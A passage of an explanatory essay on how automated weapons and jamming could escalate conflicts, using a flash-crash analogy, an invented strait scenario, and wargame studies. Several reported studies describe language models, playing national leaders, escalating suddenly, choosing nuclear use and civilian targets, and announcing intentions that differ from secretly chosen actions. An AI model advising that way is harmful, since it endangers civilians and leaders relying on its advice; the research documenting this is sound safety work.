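The pause did not solve everything. A second crisis, in individual shares, was beginning at about the same time. The E-mini market also had far fewer waiting orders afterwards than before, according to the futures industry association FIA. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

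Late information made the crash worse, though it probably did not start it, since futures fell first. ForexLive (2010) reports that New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, for over five minutes, while the exchange's private feeds lagged by an average of 0.008 seconds. Some traders were therefore using old prices while others had current ones. If jamming affected only one of two headquarters, one might similarly be using old information while the other had current information.

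### No exchange can halt both sides

Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that suspend trading when a market price moves too fast. He repeated the comparison in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The Chicago exchange could stop every E-mini trader at once because every trade passed through its computers, but no third party controls the weapons of two countries at war.

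The comparison fails in other ways too. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the day's most absurd trades, but deaths are irreversible. A pause in trading attracts bargain hunters, whereas a pause in fighting may let one side reload. More reassuringly, a physical war can't spread as fast as a crash, because missiles need time to fly while trades take microseconds. Cyberattacks and jamming can come much closer to that speed.

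The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania concludes that armed forces should copy the regulators and build in safeguards. A country can build them only into its own weapons, but that can still help, because a chain of automatic reactions continues only if both sides keep reacting.

### A 35-minute exchange

Suppose two invented countries, North and South, face each other across a strait. Both have given their machines rules for returning fire. The table shows how a minor incident could grow and who could stop it.

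| Time (min:s) | What happens | Who could stop it | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | South starts jamming to protect an exercise. | South's local commander | A telephone line to the jammer's crew |
| 0:10 | A northern drone has lost its signal and turns for home by the shortest route, across South's coastal zone. | The drone's pilot | The radio link that South is jamming |
| 1:30 | The drone enters the zone. A southern battery will fire in 15 seconds unless its supervisor objects. | The supervisor | None beyond the battery's own console |
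| 2:05 | The drone is down. A northern uncrewed boat detected the shot and fires a missile at the battery, 40 km away. | An operator ashore | A radio or satellite link to the boat |
| 2:05–4:29 | The missile flies at 1,000 km/h. | The same operator | A radio link to the missile, if it has one |
| 5:00 | The missile has killed six soldiers. South's software launches 20 drones at a naval base 100 km away. | South's regional commander | A cable to the launch site |
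| 5:00–35:00 | The drones fly at 200 km/h. | South's leaders, perhaps after a call from North's | A line between the capitals, and a radio link to the drones |

No one in this example wanted a battle, but each side has evidence that the other attacked first. South saw a drone cross its coast, and North saw South shoot down a drone that was flying home.

People have seven chances to stop the exchange. If each chance works half the time, independently of the others, the drones reach the naval base about once in 128 cases. Four of the chances need a radio link. If jamming removes all four, the drones get through once in eight cases, 16 times as often. The 1-in-128 estimate is optimistic because it assumes independence, and a shared misunderstanding could make several people fail together.

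Most of the 35 minutes pass between the drone launch at 5:00 and the drones' arrival. Leaders would almost certainly be too late to prevent the first deaths, but they might have time to prevent the much larger attack that follows. South could also require a person to approve the launch with little disadvantage. If the commander thinks for five minutes, the drones arrive after 40 minutes instead of 35, and the naval base will still be there. The battery's supervisor could not spend five minutes deciding how to respond to an incoming missile. The case for automation is therefore much stronger for intercepting weapons than for retaliating.

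### Wargames with human players

RAND tested a similar idea in a wargame published in 2020. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), co-designer Yuna Wong says the scenario had China dominating the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. Instead the fighting escalated, and Wong recalled that it was "a different game" after people died.

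RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. This is risky because giving systems more autonomy to impress an opponent also leaves people fewer chances to stop. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

This was a single exploratory game, so it can't show how often such escalation would happen, and its result depends on what the organisers assumed about future machines. A later CSIS study, *Algorithmic Stability*, used a stronger design to examine a narrower question. Its randomised crisis simulations, run in early 2023, varied what players knew about a rival's level of AI. That level had no observable effect on strategy, and players kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The two results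 are compatible, because weapons that act before their owners can respond may affect a crisis much more than knowing that a rival has AI.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run far more games if language models play all the parts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary nations, with the same model running all eight in each simulation. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

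All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 percent (misreported in the paper as 256 percent). About 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario were nuclear, compared with none for GPT-4 or Claude 2.0. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

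These models are long obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept. It is still useful as history because it showed how much the choice of model and its training could matter.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also found differences between models, in this case in how they choose targets. Drinkall ran 90 crisis simulations in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' score for accepting civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that covers only the start of a crisis would make them look safer than they are. Drinkall used public models and did not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

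### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made the games more like a real confrontation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and told only the side whose choice it had replaced.

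At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two already extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, counting each side separately when it played itself. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, the result suggests that an AI adviser that seems restrained in a test without a deadline could become much more aggressive when leaders have least time to question it.

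### Use in under 2 percent of answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, seems at first to contradict Payne. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, although the models threatened to do so in 8 to 22 percent.

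Part of the difference lies in what the studies counted. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

That is still far below 95 percent. Payne's models had an opponent to beat and a history of threats and broken promises, while those in the benchmark answered a single multiple-choice question. The format matters a lot. One version of Claude never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, while a slightly older one used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games for Payne.

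The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for evidence that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

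A headquarters could ask its software the same question five times, which takes seconds and would expose many unstable answers. Consistency is not enough, however, because Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

None of these simulations can show how often a fielded system would recommend or start an attack, because a real system would have its own instructions, data and limits, and the choices in these studies had no real consequences. The newer studies also lack human players who faced the same choices, so they can't show whether people would have done better. A War on the Rocks article argues that researchers should calibrate AI players before drawing conclusions from them. The studies show that some widely used models can behave in alarming ways, which is a good reason to test any model before it advises a commander.

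Payne's results also concern language models, whereas the machines in the strait needed only fixed rules for returning fire in the first five minutes. The results matter more for the last 30 minutes, when South's leaders might ask an AI what to do next.

### Nuclear warning and delegated authority

The economist Thomas Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to how the reciprocal fear of surprise attack can lead two sides to attack even when both want peace. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

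The same reasoning applies to missiles. Suppose a leader rates the cost of being attacked first at 100, and of attacking first and suffering retaliation at 60. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, and peace costs nothing, attacking first looks better when:

100 × p > 60

The leader would need to be more than 60 percent sure before attacking first. If the enemy's forces would mostly survive a first strike, the loss from attacking first might be 95, and the threshold would rise to 95 percent. This is why *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI depends fundamentally on second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate.

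Jamming can push both sides toward attack. A leader who loses contact with radars or submarines may take the silence for the start of an attack, which raises p, the leader's estimate of the chance of attack. The attacker may also expect weaker retaliation from a force that can't receive orders, which lowers the threshold for attacking. AI could have a similar effect if it made hidden missiles easier to find. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a RAND group of experts identified this danger. But a later RAND brief found that individual technologies usually enable deterrence failures and seldom cause them.

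Governments have tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and could not reach him. Delegation makes it less tempting to attack the president or the communication links, but it gives more people the power to make a terrible mistake while out of contact, as the captain of B-59 was.

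The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to the best-known accounts, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for lost contact with the high command. Both had to be present, so jamming alone could not have met the conditions. If both were present, authority passed to a small crew in a bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

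Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to act on a doubtful warning, because leaders could wait and still expect retaliation. That benefit depends on accurate sensors and on a crew that refuses to launch when the sensors are wrong. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes an article in which the American analyst Adam Lowther suggested that the United States may need its own automated response system. If that system had no crew, no one would be left to question the sensors before it responded.

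An officer's doubt mattered on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov later admitted that he had never been completely sure.

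In introducing the interview with Scharre, Rodriguez asks whether an AI would have been wise enough to make the same judgement as Petrov. However clever the program, the result could have depended on whether its designers had told it to require radar confirmation or to trust the satellites. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a different report from him would not necessarily have started a war. Unlike the supervisor in the strait, he had a working telephone and several minutes to decide.

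### Pauses, hotlines and rules for incidents

A pause like the exchange's would need both sides to agree beforehand. They could promise that after a first fatal incident their weapons would keep intercepting incoming missiles but would not retaliate for ten minutes. Jamming would block a broadcast order to pause, but a pause triggered by a weapon's own first shot would still work because it needs only a clock and a counter. Neither country could easily check the other's software, but each might adopt such a limit for its own protection.

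Hotlines give leaders a way to explain an accident. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up, because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to get through. The original line ran by cable through four European capitals, with a radio circuit as a backup. Jamming can't block a cable, though an enemy can cut it. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

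After two leaders agree by hotline to stop, each must still get the order to their own drones. Suppose the line between North and South works 90 percent of the time, and each capital has a 60 percent chance of reaching its own forces during jamming. If both leaders want to stop, the chance that the call connects and both forces get the order is only about a third (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 32%). A hotline would therefore help most with forces that have not yet left.

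Rules for encounters between opposing forces can prevent the first shot. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. Scharre and Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require drones that lose contact to fly home along a published route, at a set height and with their lights on, which would have given the southern battery a reason to hold fire.

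Such rules work better under jamming than any other measure here, because engineers can build them into the machines. But they depend on accurate navigation, and spoofing could send a drone off its route. An attacker could also disguise a real attack as a lost drone. A battery could reasonably accept that risk from one slow aircraft, but not from 20.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar.

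The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is worth having, but it is narrow. It does not cover conventional weapons or the software used to warn leaders of an attack, and there is no agreed way to verify it. If jamming cuts the link, a weapon that needs a person's order will not fire. But a government that fears losing its links may delegate launch authority to more officers, and a launch decision made by a submarine captain alone would still count as human control.

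At UN talks in Geneva, the 128 states that belong to a convention on conventional weapons can agree to restrict particular weapons. On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

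Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

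Many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons, though perhaps fewer than its supporters claim. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same count as including states that are merely open to negotiating one. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still influence other countries, but it would not bind two of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

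The drafters will also have to decide whether human control requires a person who can intervene throughout an attack or only limits set before launch, a question the White House memorandum left open. Armies that expect jamming will resist any rule that requires a working communications link.
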